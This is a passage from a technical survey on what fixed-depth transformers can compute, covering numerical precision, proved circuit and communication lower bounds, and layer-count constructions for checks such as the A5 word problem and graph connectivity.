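In the first column, the head size sets the limit, because the construction needs heads of 4r − 1 numbers. In the second column, the limit comes from having only 96 layers, since a window of 2^20 tokens would need 116. bf16 does not limit either column, because weights of 1/n stay within its normal range up to about 8.5 × 10^37 tokens.

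These figures are for models that simulate a Turing machine with chain of thought. With rounded weights, the guarantee covers runs of at least about 8,000 steps. The machine also has to be small. One with three tapes, ten symbols and 49 states needs about 49,000 neurons in a single feed-forward stage, which is about as many as GPT-3 has (49,152).

This construction achieves a context of 65,536 tokens, and a better one might achieve more with the same 96 layers. Brösamle and Eckstein call their bounds loose and note that a designer could often add the correction without doubling a layer. The result shows that rounding alone does not prevent long exact computations in a model of this size, but it does not establish the length at which such a model must fail.

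The theorem requires at least three exponent bits and one mantissa bit for activations, and at least four mantissa bits for attention weights. E4M3 is therefore wide enough for activations but one mantissa bit short for attention weights. FP4 has too few exponent bits for activations. The theorem does not establish whether another construction would work in these formats.

An experiment with small transformers supports emphasizing size over precision. Brösamle and Eckstein trained the transformers to solve Sudokus by writing out a search. A six-layer model trained on solutions of up to 16,384 tokens did badly on the longer ones. Switching from bf16 to fp32 did not help, but adding two layers raised accuracy to nearly 100% on solutions up to that length. Training the six-layer model on 2.5 times as much data helped only partly. The experiment covered one task with few repeated runs, and Brösamle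 and Eckstein caution that the six-layer model might succeed with other training settings.

### What one bit can cost

*Every Bit Counts* (Chakrabarti, Pitassi and Alman, February 2026) seems to suggest the opposite. It proves that for every p there is a function that a one-layer transformer can compute with p bits of precision but not with p − 1. The function tests whether two strings of 2p − 1 bits are equal, given that the first is not larger than the second as a binary number. The transformer has one attention head that outputs a single number, and uses fixed-point arithmetic.

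The lower bound comes from communication complexity, the study of how much information two parties must exchange to compute something together:

1. One person holds the first string and another holds the second.
2. The first person runs the attention head over the tokens of the first string and passes on two partial sums, the weighted values (the numerator of the average) and the weights (the denominator).
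3. The second person adds the contributions of the second string and finishes the calculation.
4. At p − 1 bits per number, the message has 2p − 2 bits, so there are fewer possible messages than strings of 2p − 1 bits. Two different strings must then produce the same message, and the second person cannot tell which of them the first person holds.

With p bits, the construction compares one half of the strings in the numerator and the other half in the denominator.

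For H heads that each output d numbers, the message has H(d + 1)p bits, where p is the number of bits in each partial sum. One layer of Gemma 3 27B has 32 heads that each output 128 numbers, so its message has 66,048 bits if the partial sums have 16 bits. At 18 bits per token, that is about 3,700 tokens. If the partial sums have 32 bits, the figure doubles to about 7,300 tokens, whether the stored values have 16 bits or 4.

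The bound applies to a single layer whose last position gives the answer. Adding a second layer avoids it. In the first layer, each token of the second string looks up its counterpart in the first string and flags any difference. In the second layer, the last position checks for a flag. Chakrabarti and colleagues say they have no comparable trade-off for several layers because nobody has the techniques to prove one. Their theorem refutes the idea that training can always make up for lost bits, but it does not show that a 62-layer verifier loses anything when its developer switches from bf16 to FP8.

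They also trained one-layer models with two heads and vectors of four numbers to test equality, then reduced the precision p. The message in these models has 10p bits, so the theory rules out perfect accuracy when 10p is less than the string length.

| String length | Bits per number | Does the bound rule out perfect accuracy? | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | No | 95% |
| 100 | 8 | Yes | 94% |
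| 100 | 4 | Yes | 59% |
| 15 | 8 | No | 100% |
| 15 | 4 | No | 72% |

Accuracy falls with precision, as Chakrabarti and colleagues expected, but it does not follow the bound closely. At length 100, the models did about as well just below the threshold as above it. This is possible because the bound is about being correct on every input, while the test measures average accuracy. At length 15, 4-bit models did poorly although the bound allows them to succeed. Results also varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 12 to 17 percentage points at length 100. The experiment shows that crude rounding hurts these small models, but it gives little support for the exact one-bit threshold.

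### How rounding changes real outputs

Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, measured the effect of rounding on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 28-layer model from 2024. They ran 500 short questions through different programs with the same weights and compared the scores for the first token of the answer. The last column gives the share of questions whose highest-scoring token changed.

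| What changed | Largest change in any token's score, on average | Different first token |
|---|---|---|
| Separate to fused attention, both in fp32 | 0.00006 | 0% |
| fp32 to fp16 | 0.03 | 0.6% |
| Batch of 1 to batch of 50, in bf16 | 0.28 | 1.0% |
| fp32 to bf16 | 0.26 | 1.8% |
| bf16 to weights rounded to FP8 | 0.99 | 3.6% |
| Separate to fused attention, both in bf16 | 2.08 | 8.0% |

The scores moved about eight times as far in bf16 as in fp16, which matches fp16's three extra bits of mantissa. Batch size matters because a program may add numbers in a different order when it handles more requests at once.

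The largest effect, 8.0%, comes from the choice between two mathematically equivalent implementations of attention. The separate version writes out the matrix of attention scores and its softmax, the attention weights, and rounds both to bf16. According to Wu and Xu, the fused version keeps these intermediate results in fp32. Because the separate version rounds both, the comparison doesn't show which rounding does more harm. Brösamle and Eckstein, by contrast, describe rounding the attention weights as normal practice, so anyone who needs to know whether a verifier rounds them has to check the program that runs it.

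Nearly all the changes occurred on questions where the model's top two scores were close. For the fp16 programs and the bf16 programs with fused attention, every changed token came from one of the 39 questions where those scores were less than 0.25 apart. A different first token may change only the wording of the answer.

The figures show that the phrase "the function the model computes" is slightly ambiguous. A circuit that adds numbers in a tree, as in the depth calculations for Gemma, may disagree with the deployed program on a small share of inputs even if both use the same weights and number format. The questions had a median length of 40 tokens, so the figures don't show how rounding errors behave in a proof of 100,000 tokens.

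### Choosing an assumption

An impossibility claim should assume generous precision. If no transformer with log precision can do a check at every length, then no transformer with constant precision can either, because AC0 lies inside TC0. But the most useful statements at log precision rely on the conjecture that TC0 ≠ NC1. Constant precision allows some unconditional results, such as the proof that a transformer cannot decide in one pass, at every length, whether a string has an odd number of ones. Before applying such a result at a particular length, it is worth checking the accumulator's precision, because a 32-bit total can still hold an exact count at a million tokens.

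A claim that a model can do a check should assume as little precision as possible. If a construction works with rounded activations and weights, it also works in a deployed model that rounds less. One that needs exact arithmetic may fail at position 7 once its values are rounded. Assuming unlimited precision is useful only for impossibility results, such as the theorem by Qiao and colleagues about changing a single token, because those results then hold for every numerical format.

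An estimate for one model at one length should state the number formats of the stored values, attention weights and running sums, and use them in the gate count. It doesn't need to name a complexity class.

A change of program can flip a verdict if the scores for "accept" and "reject" are close. Wu and Xu proved that the top token cannot change if its lead is more than twice the largest change in any score. For the fp16 programs and the bf16 programs with fused attention, the largest change from fp32 on any question was 0.85, so a lead of more than 1.7 would have been safe on that set. For long proofs, the developer would have to measure the change again at that length.

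## Look for a proved lower bound at the given size

A theorem can prove that a model is unable to perform a check at a given input length only if it shows that the check needs more gates or more depth than the model's forward pass has. At its full context of 128,000 tokens, Gemma 3 27B's forward pass has about 10^19 two-input gates. Its depth is about 700,000 levels of two-input gates, or about 10,000 levels of threshold gates.

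No theorem about circuits alone can show that this model is unable to solve the A5 word problem at that length. A circuit can multiply 128,000 permutations in pairs in 17 rounds, with depth 51 and about 5 × 10^8 AND gates, which is far inside both limits. A proof would have to use a property of the model that circuits in general lack, such as its small number of attention layers or its shared weights.

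Other checks, such as running an arbitrary program for a million steps, have no known shallow method and could need more depth than a pass has, but the proved lower bounds on depth are far below that.

### Wires in threshold circuits

The standard lower bound for threshold circuits of any constant depth concerns parity, the question of whether a string of n bits has an odd number of ones. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Saks proved in 1997 that a threshold circuit of depth d needs at least

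n^(1 + cθ^(−d))

wires to compute it. A wire is a connection into a gate, and c and θ are constants, with θ about 2.41. The same bound holds for the A5 word problem, because a circuit for that problem can also compute parity. One replaces each 1 in the string with the permutation that swaps places 1 and 2 and places 3 and 4, and each 0 with the identity.

With c set to one, the bound for a million bits is as follows.

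| Depth | Wires needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11 million |
| 3 | 2.7 million |
| 5 | 1.2 million |
| 10 | 1,002,000 |
| 20 | 1,000,000 plus a third of a wire |
| 32 | 1,000,000 plus 0.000008 of a wire |

Any circuit for parity has to read all million bits, so it needs at least a million wires. From depth 19 onwards, the theorem raises that bound by less than one wire. At depth 32, the exponent exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10^-13, and a small model with 32 layers has a greater depth than that when measured in threshold gates.

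The bound weakens as circuits get deeper because the proof removes one level of gates at a time by fixing some of the input bits, which leaves fewer free bits for the next level. A better proof could not avoid this weakening for parity, because parity has circuits whose wire count follows a formula of the same form, according to the open-problem catalogue entry *TC0 wires*.

Counting gates instead of wires gives larger lower bounds, but only at depth 2. *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits* (Chen, Tal and Wang, 2026) proves that for every ε > 0 some function needs n^(2.5−ε) gates. Ignoring ε and constants, that is 10^15 gates at n = 10^6. The function is in E^NP, the class of problems that an exponential-time algorithm can solve with instant answers to NP questions, so no one would ask a verifier to compute it. For a function computable in polynomial time, the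 best lower bound the paper cites is n^(1.5−ε), or about 10^9 gates.

Chen and colleagues used a method introduced by Ryan Williams of MIT. It derives a lower bound for a type of circuit from an algorithm that estimates, somewhat faster than by trying all 2^n inputs, how often a circuit of that type outputs 1. The catalogue entry *Extend the nontrivial-SAT frontier past ACC0∘THR* reports that no such algorithm is known for general polynomial-size threshold circuits of depth 3, which are thousands of levels shallower than a forward pass.

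Exponential lower bounds are known for parts of TC0, but they also weaken as depth grows. In *Improved Circuit Lower Bounds and Quantum-Classical Separations*, Grewal and Kumar studied circuits with AND, OR, NOT and parity gates, plus gates that count ones only up to a small limit. They proved that such circuits of depth d need 2^Ω(n^(1/(2(d−1)))) gates to compute the majority of n bits, where Ω hides a constant factor in the exponent. If that factor is one and n = 10^6, the bound is about 10^301 gates at depth 2, 3 × 10^9 at depth 3 and 49 at depth 5.

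The AC0 results for constant-precision transformers have the same weakness. Johan Håstad's 1980s lower bound for parity has 1/(d−1) instead of 1/(2(d−1)), and at depth 20 it gives a minimum of about four gates.

### How a better wire bound would separate TC0 from NC1

The parity bound is useless in an estimate, but a version with a better constant would settle the main conjecture. Chen and Tell proved in 2019 that TC0 ≠ NC1 follows if, for every constant θ > 1, some NC1-complete problem needs n^(1+θ^(−d)) wires at all sufficiently large depths d. The A5 word problem shows why:

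1. Suppose that TC0 = NC1. Threshold circuits of some fixed depth and polynomial size then solve the word problem. Say they have depth 10 and n³ wires.
2. Cut a list of n permutations into blocks of b and use one small circuit for each block. This takes (n/b) × b³ = nb² wires and leaves a list of n/b permutations.
3. Do the same with the new list. Because it is shorter, the same number of wires now allows longer blocks.
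4. With the best choice of block lengths, r rounds need n^(1+δ) wires each, where δ = 1/(1.5^r − 1). Ten rounds have a total depth of 100 and need about n^1.018 wires each.

The excess δ shrinks exponentially with depth d, roughly as 1.04^(−d). A proof that the problem needs more than n^(1+δ) wires would contradict the assumption in step 1. The existing bound is too weak to do this, because at depth 100 it excludes only circuits with fewer than about n^(1+2.41^(−100)) wires.

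The bound has to hold for every θ above 1, because 1.04 would move closer to 1 if the circuits in step 1 were deeper or had more wires. Improving θ from 2.41 to 2.40 would therefore not be enough. Allender and Koucký proved in 2010 that a bound of n^(1+ε) wires for evaluating Boolean formulas, with the same ε at every depth, would also suffice.

Even a successful proof would barely constrain a single model. With θ = 1.001, depth 10,000 and n = 10^6, the bound would require only about 1,000,630 wires. The blocks in the argument are also unrealistic at this length, because with ten rounds, the first round would multiply the million permutations in blocks of 1.13.

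### The natural-proofs barrier

Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich explained in the 1990s why superpolynomial bounds for TC0 are so hard to prove. Many lower-bound proofs single out a property of Boolean functions that meets three conditions:

- No function with small circuits of the relevant type has the property.
- A computer can test for the property in time polynomial in 2^n, the length of the function's full table of values.
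- A noticeable share of all functions have the property.

Razborov and Rudich called such proofs natural. Pseudorandom functions, which cryptography relies on, are an obstacle to them. A pseudorandom function is determined by a short secret key, but no efficient test can distinguish it from a random function. Naor and Reingold constructed candidates that TC0 circuits can compute. A natural proof against TC0 would provide a test that distinguishes these candidates from random functions, because random functions would pass it fairly often and the candidates never would.

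This argument needs the third condition. As Aaronson explains in *A Woitian links, links, links post (slightly stale but still edible)*, without it a random function might pass the test with probability only 2^(−cn), which is too low for the test to tell the two kinds apart.

Grewal and Kumar note that the barrier covers both classic techniques, random restrictions and approximation by polynomials. If the cryptography is secure, the barrier limits the kinds of proof that can work, but it doesn't make TC0 ≠ NC1 any less likely to be true. Chen and Tell's route may avoid the barrier because few functions split into blocks the way a word problem does. A proof that relied on this structure would therefore not apply to a noticeable share of all functions.

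### Communication bounds for attention

Communication complexity gives bounds that use the structure of a transformer. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) studies function composition. The prompt lists two functions g and f, each as a table with n entries, and the model must compute f(g(x)). Examples include finding the mother of Ann's father, or finding the statement of the lemma that step 40 of a proof cites.

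Chakrabarti and colleagues used the same argument for equal strings, except that here one person holds the table for f and another holds g and x. The message again has H(d + 1)p bits, for H heads, d numbers per head and p bits per sum. The person holding f does not know which entry g(x) will select, so the message has to determine the whole table, which takes n log2 n bits. If H(d + 1)p is less than n log2 n, the layer must give some wrong answers.

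| Attention layer | Bits in the message | Table size above which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, 16-bit sums | 66,048 | 5,300 entries |
| Gemma 3 27B, 32-bit sums | 132,096 | 9,900 entries |
| 128 heads of 128 numbers, 32-bit sums | 528,384 | 35,000 entries |

The last row uses the width assumed earlier for a model with a trillion weights. If every entry is one token, two tables of 35,000 entries each take 70,000 tokens, which fits easily into current context windows.

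The theorem also gives a lower bound on the error rate. If the message is R bits too short, the layer is wrong on at least a fraction R/(3n log2 n) of random functions and queries. For the widest layer and tables of 100,000 entries, the error rate is at least 23%. The theorem therefore limits what one layer can do at realistic widths and lengths, without relying on any conjecture.

A second layer removes the limit, because the last position can look up g(x) in the first layer and f(g(x)) in the second. The proof technique also fails, because every position may now hold its own sums from the layer before. For a million tokens and the widest layer, the message grows to about 5 × 10^11 bits, while the whole prompt has fewer than 2 × 10^7 bits. A communication bound can't exceed the length of the prompt, since one person could send the whole prompt.

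Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) found a way around this for decoders in *Theoretical Limitations of Multi-layer Transformer*, which contains the first unconditional bound for more than one layer. It exploits the fact that a position in a decoder draws only on earlier positions. The task is to compose L functions in sequence. A decoder with L + 1 layers can do this with short vectors, but one with L layers fails whenever

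Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L)),

where n is the prompt length.

For the widest layer in the table, Hdp is 2^19. The inequality then requires a prompt of 2^304 tokens, or about 3 × 10^91, for L = 1, and about 10^1464 tokens for L = 2. The older theorem is therefore far stronger for a single layer. The exponent 2^(−4L) may well be an artefact of the proof, but even a much better exponent of 1/L would not help, because the bound would still not apply to two layers until the prompt reached 2^38 tokens, about 270 billion.

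### A logic problem that no model can decide

Some concrete lower bounds are enormous. Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer proved one in 1974 and published it in 2002 as *Cosmological Lower Bound on the Circuit Complexity of a Small Problem in Logic*. The problem is to decide whether a given sentence about whole numbers and finite sets of them is true. The sentences are written in a simple formal language that can express that one number comes directly after another and that a number belongs to a set. For example, "Every non-empty finite set has a largest member" is a true sentence.

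A circuit that gives the right answer for every sentence of up to 610 characters needs at least 10^125 two-input gates. A verifier therefore cannot judge all such sentences correctly in one forward pass, even with a generous limit of 10^26 gates. Chain of thought does not make this feasible, because a model the size of Gemma 3 27B, at 10^14 gates per token, would have to write about 10^111 tokens. Stockmeyer and Meyer extended the result to circuits that use random bits, so sampling tokens at random does not avoid the bound either.

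The proof starts from Shannon's counting argument, which shows that most functions of a few hundred bits need astronomically large circuits. Counting doesn't identify any of these functions, but the logical language is expressive enough that a short sentence can define one and assert that its value on a particular string is 1. A circuit that decides whether each short sentence is true must therefore contain a circuit for that function.

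This method works only for problems that can express a search through all smaller circuits, so it doesn't carry over to ordinary proof and program checks, which take polynomial time. The bound also applies only to a verifier that sees nothing but the sentence and must always be right, so it doesn't rule out a model that correctly judges most of the sentences people write.

### The 2026 bounds for general circuits

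For problems closer to what verifiers do, the proved lower bounds on general circuit size are only a few times the input length. *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) gives the record for an explicit function as 3.1n two-input gates, which Li and Yang proved in 2022, and mentions a newer preprint with 3.5n. *A (17/7−o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT* (2026) cites a paper with a bound of about 4n. For a million-bit input, these bounds are between three and four million gates, while the pass uses 10^19.

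Depth bounds are equally weak. The best ones come from formulas, which are circuits that use each gate's output only once. A circuit of depth D unfolds into a formula with at most 2^D inputs, and the strongest known lower bound on the size of formulas with AND, OR and NOT gates is about n³. At n = 10^6, this gives a lower bound of about 60 on depth, while the pass has a depth of 700,000.

#### Element distinctness

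The bound of n(log n)^a gates for element distinctness, the problem of checking that a list has no repeated entries, comes from OpenAI's matrix-multiplication paper of November 24, 2026. A verifier might do this check to confirm that a proof never uses one name for two objects. According to Fakti.bg, earlier bounds for general circuits on comparable problems were only linear. Williams and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University noticed the new bound while reading the paper, which did not present it as a separate discovery. Infobae reports that proving the bound takes little mathematics beyond the matrix result, which the proof checker Lean has verified, and that Zamir is sure the bound is correct.

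The table gives the bound at n = 10^6 for three possible values of a, with a leading constant of one.

| a | Gates |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.03 million |
| 0.5 | 4.5 million |
| 1 | 20 million |

The bound would exceed the 10^19 gates of Gemma's pass only if *a* were about 10. Element distinctness takes far fewer gates than that, because a circuit can sort the list and compare neighbouring entries. A standard sorting network for a million numbers has about 10^8 comparators, so at 20 bits per number and roughly 200 gates per comparator it uses about 2 × 10^10 gates. No lower bound can exceed this figure, so no proof about element distinctness can rule out a current model on circuit size.

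Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* describes how the two results fit together. A matrix multiplication exponent below 9/4 would provide identities for compressing many sorting networks into one. Repeated compression would then reduce the work of checking lists below the proved minimum.

#### Matrices and permanents

The bound of n^(9/4)/2 operations for multiplying two n × n matrices holds at every size from 2 × 2 upwards. This is possible because a method for one size can be applied to larger matrices by treating blocks as single entries. A method that used unusually few operations at any one size would therefore lower the exponent for all sizes. The factor of one half accounts for converting an arbitrary method into one that can be repeated in this way.

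Suppose a prompt of a million tokens contains two matrices and their claimed product, with one token per entry. Each matrix then has about 577 rows, and the lower bound for multiplying them is about 820,000 multiplications or divisions. A forward pass does far more operations than that. The verifier can also avoid multiplying the two matrices together by multiplying both sides of the claimed equation by the same random vector, which takes about a million multiplications and exposes almost every false product.

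Permanents are a better candidate for a check that is too large for one pass. The permanent of a matrix is its determinant with every minus sign in the formula changed to a plus, so for a 2 × 2 matrix it is ad + bc. On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI published proofs of VP ≠ VNP. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* explains that this means no circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the matrix.

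For a 40 × 40 matrix, the classic method takes about 4 × 10^13 multiplications, which is about as many multiply-adds as Gemma 3 27B performs when it reads the 1,600 entries at one token each. For larger matrices, the method soon needs more arithmetic than the model performs in that reading pass. But this compares the model with only one known method. VP ≠ VNP gives no minimum operation count for a 40 × 40 matrix, and it covers only addition and multiplication, while a transformer also rounds and compares numbers.

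Eric Allender proved in 1999 that uniform TC0 circuits cannot compute the permanent. Together with Chiang's theorem, this means that no transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute permanents of every size in one pass. This result does not depend on any unproved conjecture, but it is also asymptotic.

### Attention bounds after the exponential time hypothesis

Some published limits on attention assume the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH). It concerns k-SAT, the problem of satisfying a list of conditions that each involve at most k variables. Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare* quotes Williams explaining that, under SETH, no algorithm solves k-SAT on n variables for every k in 1.999^n steps, or with any other base below 2. Alman and Song showed in 2023 that, under SETH, no algorithm can accurately approximate attention over n tokens in n^(2−ε) steps, for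 any ε > 0, when the numbers in the queries and keys are large enough.

OpenAI's refutation of the ordinary Exponential Time Hypothesis, dated October 26, 2026, also refutes SETH, because SETH implies the ordinary hypothesis. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, Lean has verified a slightly weaker running time than the paper gives, but it is enough for the refutation. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that the paper's algorithm is deterministic and counts the solutions of formulas of any fixed width in subexponential time. The algorithm therefore solves k-SAT for every fixed k in far fewer than 1.999^n steps when n is large. Alman and Song's theorem that attention takes quadratic time if SETH holds is still correct, but it no longer supports any conclusion about attention.

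This does not mean anyone has a faster way to compute attention. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* reports that Anthropic, which published its own refutation hours later, says its result has no bearing on solving formulas in practice.

Bounds based on the orthogonal vectors conjecture are more secure. The conjecture states that no algorithm can decide in n^(2−ε) steps whether two sets of n binary vectors contain a perpendicular pair, when the vectors are somewhat longer than log n. SETH implies this conjecture, but the conjecture is not known to imply SETH, so it could still be true. It has lost its main supporting argument, though, so before citing a quadratic bound for attention, it is worth checking which assumption the proof uses.

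None of this changes what an ordinary transformer can verify, because full attention already does a quadratic amount of work and so the bounds never restricted it. The bounds were arguments against replacing full attention with a method that does less computation, such as a state-space model, for tasks that compare every pair of items in a long text.

The refutation also gives lower bounds through Williams's method. A circuit with n inputs and m two-input gates can be written as a 3-SAT formula with N = n + m variables. The new algorithm takes roughly exp(N/√log N) steps, so it beats trying all 2^n inputs as long as m is below about n√log n. That is enough to show that some problem in E^NP has no linear-size circuits, but far from enough for TC0, where circuits may have n² or n^10 gates.

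### Where TC0 ≠ NC1 stands

The separation was unproved when the *TC0 wires* entry was last checked, in August 2026, and the entry listed no improvement on the constant 2.41 for parity or any NC1-complete problem. The results of October and November don't prove it. The bound for element distinctness grows more slowly than n^(1+ε) for every ε > 0, and the problem is already in AC0, since a circuit can compare all pairs of entries at once. VP ≠ VNP is about arithmetic circuits and has no known consequence for threshold gates.

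The outlook for a proof has nevertheless improved. Williams called the technique behind the element-distinctness bound a completely new framework for thinking about the limits of computation, according to Infobae. Zamir suggested that the chance that anyone ever resolves P versus NP, a much harder problem than TC0 versus NC1, had risen from perhaps 1% to 5%. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reports that Aaronson felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far away.

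## Find the input length that a given number of layers can handle

A construction specifies a transformer that does a check correctly on every input up to some length, so it gives an input length that a model with that many layers could handle. It doesn't prove that training would find the right weights, and a better construction might handle longer inputs with the same number of layers. No proved lower bound gives a length at which a full-size model must fail an ordinary check.

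### Eight steps in three rounds

The eight-line swap program takes eight steps if the lines run in order. But we can work out the effect of a block of lines without knowing the list it starts from, and write that effect as the arrangement the block produces from 12345. Line 3 swaps places 1 and 2, and line 4 swaps places 3 and 4, so their combined effect is 21435.

| Round | Blocks | Effects |
|---|---|---|
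| 1 | Lines 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 | 35142, 21435, 52314, 13542 |
| 2 | Lines 1–4, 5–8 | 53412, 53412 |
| 3 | Lines 1–8 | 24153 |

Two effects are combined by using the digits of the second to pick digits from the first. Combining 35142 with 21435 means taking the second, first, fourth, third and fifth digits of 35142, which gives 53412. Both halves of this program happen to have this effect, so the third round combines 53412 with itself and gives 24153, the correct final list.

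A variant called parallel prefix computes the state of the list after each line, in the same number of rounds. In the first round, each position combines its line with the line before it. In the second, it combines its block of two lines with the block of two that ends just before it, and in the third it does the same with blocks of four. After three rounds, position 6 holds the effect of lines 1 to 6, and position 8 holds the effect of all eight.

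The method works for any machine that reads its input once and has a fixed number of states. The inputs that such a machine accepts form a regular language. Each input symbol maps states to states, and two such maps combine into a third map. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) used this in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* to show that a transformer can follow any such machine for n steps with a number of layers proportional to log n.

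### The layers it costs

Merrill and Sabharwal gave an explicit count in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*. For every regular language and every n, a transformer with

4⌈log2 n⌉ + 5

layers gives the right verdict on all inputs of up to n symbols. At the start, every position is active and holds the effect of its own symbol. Each round then takes four layers, which do the following:

1. Each active position finds the nearest active position to its left and copies the effect stored there.
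2. A feed-forward stage looks up the combined effect in a table of all pairs.
3. The model writes the result and erases the old values. A layer can only add to a vector, so it erases a value by adding its negative.
4. Every second active position becomes inactive.

When n is not a power of two, some blocks would be left out, so an end marker collects their effects. This takes one extra round, and a last layer looks up the verdict, which accounts for the 5.

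The four-layer round uses weights that depend on the round number. If the model loops through the same layers, it has to use division to compute which positions are active, and each round takes eight layers, for a total of 8⌈log2 n⌉ + 9 layers.

| Layers | Longest input, separate weights | Longest input, looped weights |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 64 | 4 |
| 62 | 16,384 | 64 |
| 80 | 262,144 | 256 |

With 32 layers, subtracting 5 leaves 27, which is enough for six rounds of four layers each, so the limit is 2^6, or 64 symbols. The introduction to Merrill and Sabharwal's paper gives 107 symbols for 32 layers and 440,000 for 80. Those figures come from solving 4 log2 n + 5 = d without rounding the logarithm up, which counts the three leftover layers as three quarters of a round. The formal corollary's figures are too low, at about 54 and 220,000. The formula with its rounding gives the right limits,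 64 and 262,144.

The length n is measured in tokens, so if each swap takes eight tokens to write, 262,144 tokens hold only 32,768 swaps. In a trace with gaps, the number of layers needed depends on the length of the longest gap. If the longest gap is 20 one-token swaps, the model needs five rounds, or about 25 layers, however long the whole trace is.

The guarantee also assumes idealized arithmetic. The model finds positions using the code (i, 1, −i, −1), which fails before position 8,000 even in 64-bit arithmetic. The construction therefore can't run at length 262,144 in an ordinary number format, even though 80 layers are enough in theory. Writing positions in binary would require recalculating the layer count.

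### Graph connectivity

Merrill and Sabharwal's second construction decides whether a path leads from one vertex of a graph to another. A verifier faces this problem when a proof leaves out a series of single-premise inferences. For n vertices, the construction needs

18 + 2⌈log2 n⌉

layers. The prompt starts with n² tokens that record, for each pair of vertices, whether an edge joins them. Another n³ blank padding tokens follow, one for each triple (i, k, j), to provide working space. Seventeen layers work out which pair or triple each position represents and load the edges. After that, two layers double the length of path that the model can detect:

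1. The position for (i, k, j) checks whether the model already knows a path from i to k and one from k to j.
2. The position for (i, j) checks whether this succeeded for any k.

A last layer reads off the answer for the two vertices in question.

| Layers | Vertices that the depth allows | Positions for that many vertices |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 128 | 2.1 million |
| 62 | 4.2 million | 7 × 10^19 |
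| 80 | 2.1 billion | 10^28 |

The padding makes the 80-layer limit unusable, although the paper describes it as practically unbounded. A graph with n vertices takes n² + n³ positions including padding, which is 2,113,536 for 128 vertices. A million-token context has room for at most 99 vertices, which take 980,100 positions, while 100 take 1,010,000. Since 32 layers are enough for 99 vertices, adding more would not let the model handle a larger graph in that context.

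A decoder needs more positions because step 2 runs at the start of the prompt and reads padding that comes later, and a position in a decoder can't read ahead. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved that adding one more copy of the whole input for each layer solves this. For 32 vertices, the first construction needs 28 layers and about 34,000 positions, so the decoder needs 29 times as many positions, or about 980,000. At 33 vertices, the decoder's input no longer fits into a million tokens.

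The problem itself doesn't require this padding. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* that a transformer can find the connected parts of a graph from a plain list of its edges. The number of layers grows with the logarithm of the longest distance within a part, and the length of the vectors grows as a small power of the number of edges. The theorem doesn't state its constants, so we can't use it to calculate an input length for a 32-layer model.

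#### Chains of single references

Many chains of references in a proof are simpler than a general graph because each reference points to one earlier place. Sanford and colleagues studied a task of this kind, in which the model finds the previous occurrence of the current letter, moves to the letter after it, and repeats this k times. The string baebcabebdea ends in *a*. The previous *a* has *b* after it, so one hop gives *b*. The *b* before that one has *c* after it, so two hops give *c*.

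Their construction follows k hops using ⌊log2 k⌋ + 2 layers, with one attention head per layer and no padding. A million hops take 21 layers. The layer count assumes that the feed-forward stage can compute any function of one position's vector, so it doesn't account for the width needed to do this.

In training, models with four, five and six layers learned to follow up to 4, 8 and 16 hops respectively on strings of 100 letters from a four-letter alphabet, matching the formula. Each doubling of the number of hops therefore takes one more layer, compared with four more per doubling in the construction for regular languages. A layer count for one kind of check can't be assumed to hold for another, even when both grow with log n.

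### What training reaches on the A5 word problem

Merrill and Sabharwal also measured how the length that a model can learn depends on its depth. They trained transformers on 100 million A5 sequences, with the correct running product as the label at every position. Vectors had 512 numbers, and depth ranged from 6 to 24 layers in steps of three. For each depth, they recorded the last position at which the best of three to eight runs was right at least 95% of the time. A straight line fits the results well (r² = 0.93):

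depth = 4.8 log2 n − 15.8.

| Layers | Length guaranteed by the construction | Length from the fit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 23 |
| 12 | 2 | 55 |
| 24 | 16 | 310 |
| 32 | 64 | 1,000 |
| 62 | 16,384 | 76,000 |
| 80 | 262,144 | 1 million |

The trained models handle much longer inputs than the construction at every depth in the experiment. The construction needs only 4 more layers each time the input length doubles, which is fewer than the trained models need, but it handles such short inputs at low depth that it catches up only at 109 layers and 67 million symbols.

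#### Extrapolating beyond 24 layers

The last three rows of the table extrapolate beyond the experiment. They assume that each doubling of input length still requires another 4.8 layers, but the line can't hold everywhere, since it gives a model with no layers a length of about 10. Small errors in the slope also change the estimates a lot. If the slope were 10% steeper, with the line still passing through the middle of the data, the 80-layer figure would drop to about 430,000. If it were 10% shallower, the figure would rise to 2.9 million.

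Extrapolation also assumes that training keeps working. Training directly on long sequences failed, so Merrill and Sabharwal started with sequences of length 2 and repeatedly doubled the length. The first 24-layer models reached the limit of 128 in their training data, so finding how far they could go required new runs with sequences of up to 512. With the same method, an 80-layer model would have to train on sequences of about a million permutations. Nobody knows whether training would still find a solution at that depth, or whether 512 numbers per vector would be enough.

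Training only on short sequences is unlikely to be a substitute. Liu, Ash and colleagues trained models of up to 16 layers to follow 19 machines for 100 steps. The best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy for each machine, including those for A5 and for all permutations of five objects. But in tests on two simpler tasks, accuracy fell sharply on sequences longer than those in training.

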